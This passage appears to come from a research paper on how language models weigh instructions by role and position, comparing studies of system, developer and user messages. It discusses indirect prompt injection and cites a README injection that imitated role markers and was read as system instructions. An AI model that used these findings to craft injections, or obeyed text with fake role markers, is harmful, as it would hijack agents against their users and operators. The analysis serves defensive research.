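The same model can therefore favour the first instruction within a message and the last across messages. In an indirect injection, the user's request and the injected text are in different messages, so the second row is the closer comparison. Its result fits the advantage of late text in Qwen models, but not the further gain from moving an instruction to the end of the same document, because the instruction stays in the same message.

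The system score cannot explain that gain either, but it does not contradict it. In gpt-oss-20b the score had fallen to about 5% by token 100, and an injected instruction on a web page usually starts much later, so moving it from the top of the page to the bottom would leave its score close to zero. An injection can also succeed by passing for a user's request, which needs no system authority. Real requests often come shortly before the answer, so a late position might make text look more like the user's. Nobody has tested this with the role probes, since the position experiment reported only the system score.

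Message boundaries also make an earlier comparison of role slots harder to interpret. Balp-Straffon and colleagues measured how often eight models followed a system instruction over a conflicting user instruction, then put both in the user message and measured how often the models followed the first one. Using the system slot raised this rate in three models, by up to 45 points in Gemma-4-31B, barely changed it in two, and lowered it in three, by up to 29 points in Llama-3.1-8B. But the two setups also differ in whether the instructions share a message. If Llama resembles the models that Laddha and colleagues tested, separating the instructions would by itself weaken the first one, and some of the drop would not come from the system role.

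Laddha and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the operator's line in its own message and changing only that message's role. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, every model followed the line over the competing instruction less often when it was in the real system or developer message than when it was in a user message labelled as the operator's policy. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 points. However, the templates put tool definitions in the system or developer message, so changing the role also moved the line relative to those definitions. In formatting tasks, which had no tools, no model followed the line less often when it had the real role.

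The gpt-oss results are the hardest to reconcile with a role set by position alone. When the operator's line came last, the models followed it in about 88% of conflicts if it was in a developer message and 54–63% if it was in a labelled user message. The marker must have given the line authority even late in the prompt, yet one of the two models was gpt-oss-20b, in which a late system prompt had a system score of only 5%. The developer role is not identical to the system role, and these prompts were properly formed, unlike the shuffled chats. Even so, a low system score evidently does not mean that the marker has no effect on a model's behaviour.

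Text that imitates role markers may also gain authority late in a prompt. *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* reports that the version of the README instruction that worked best at the end of the file had imitated role markers, and that gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning described that version as system instructions.
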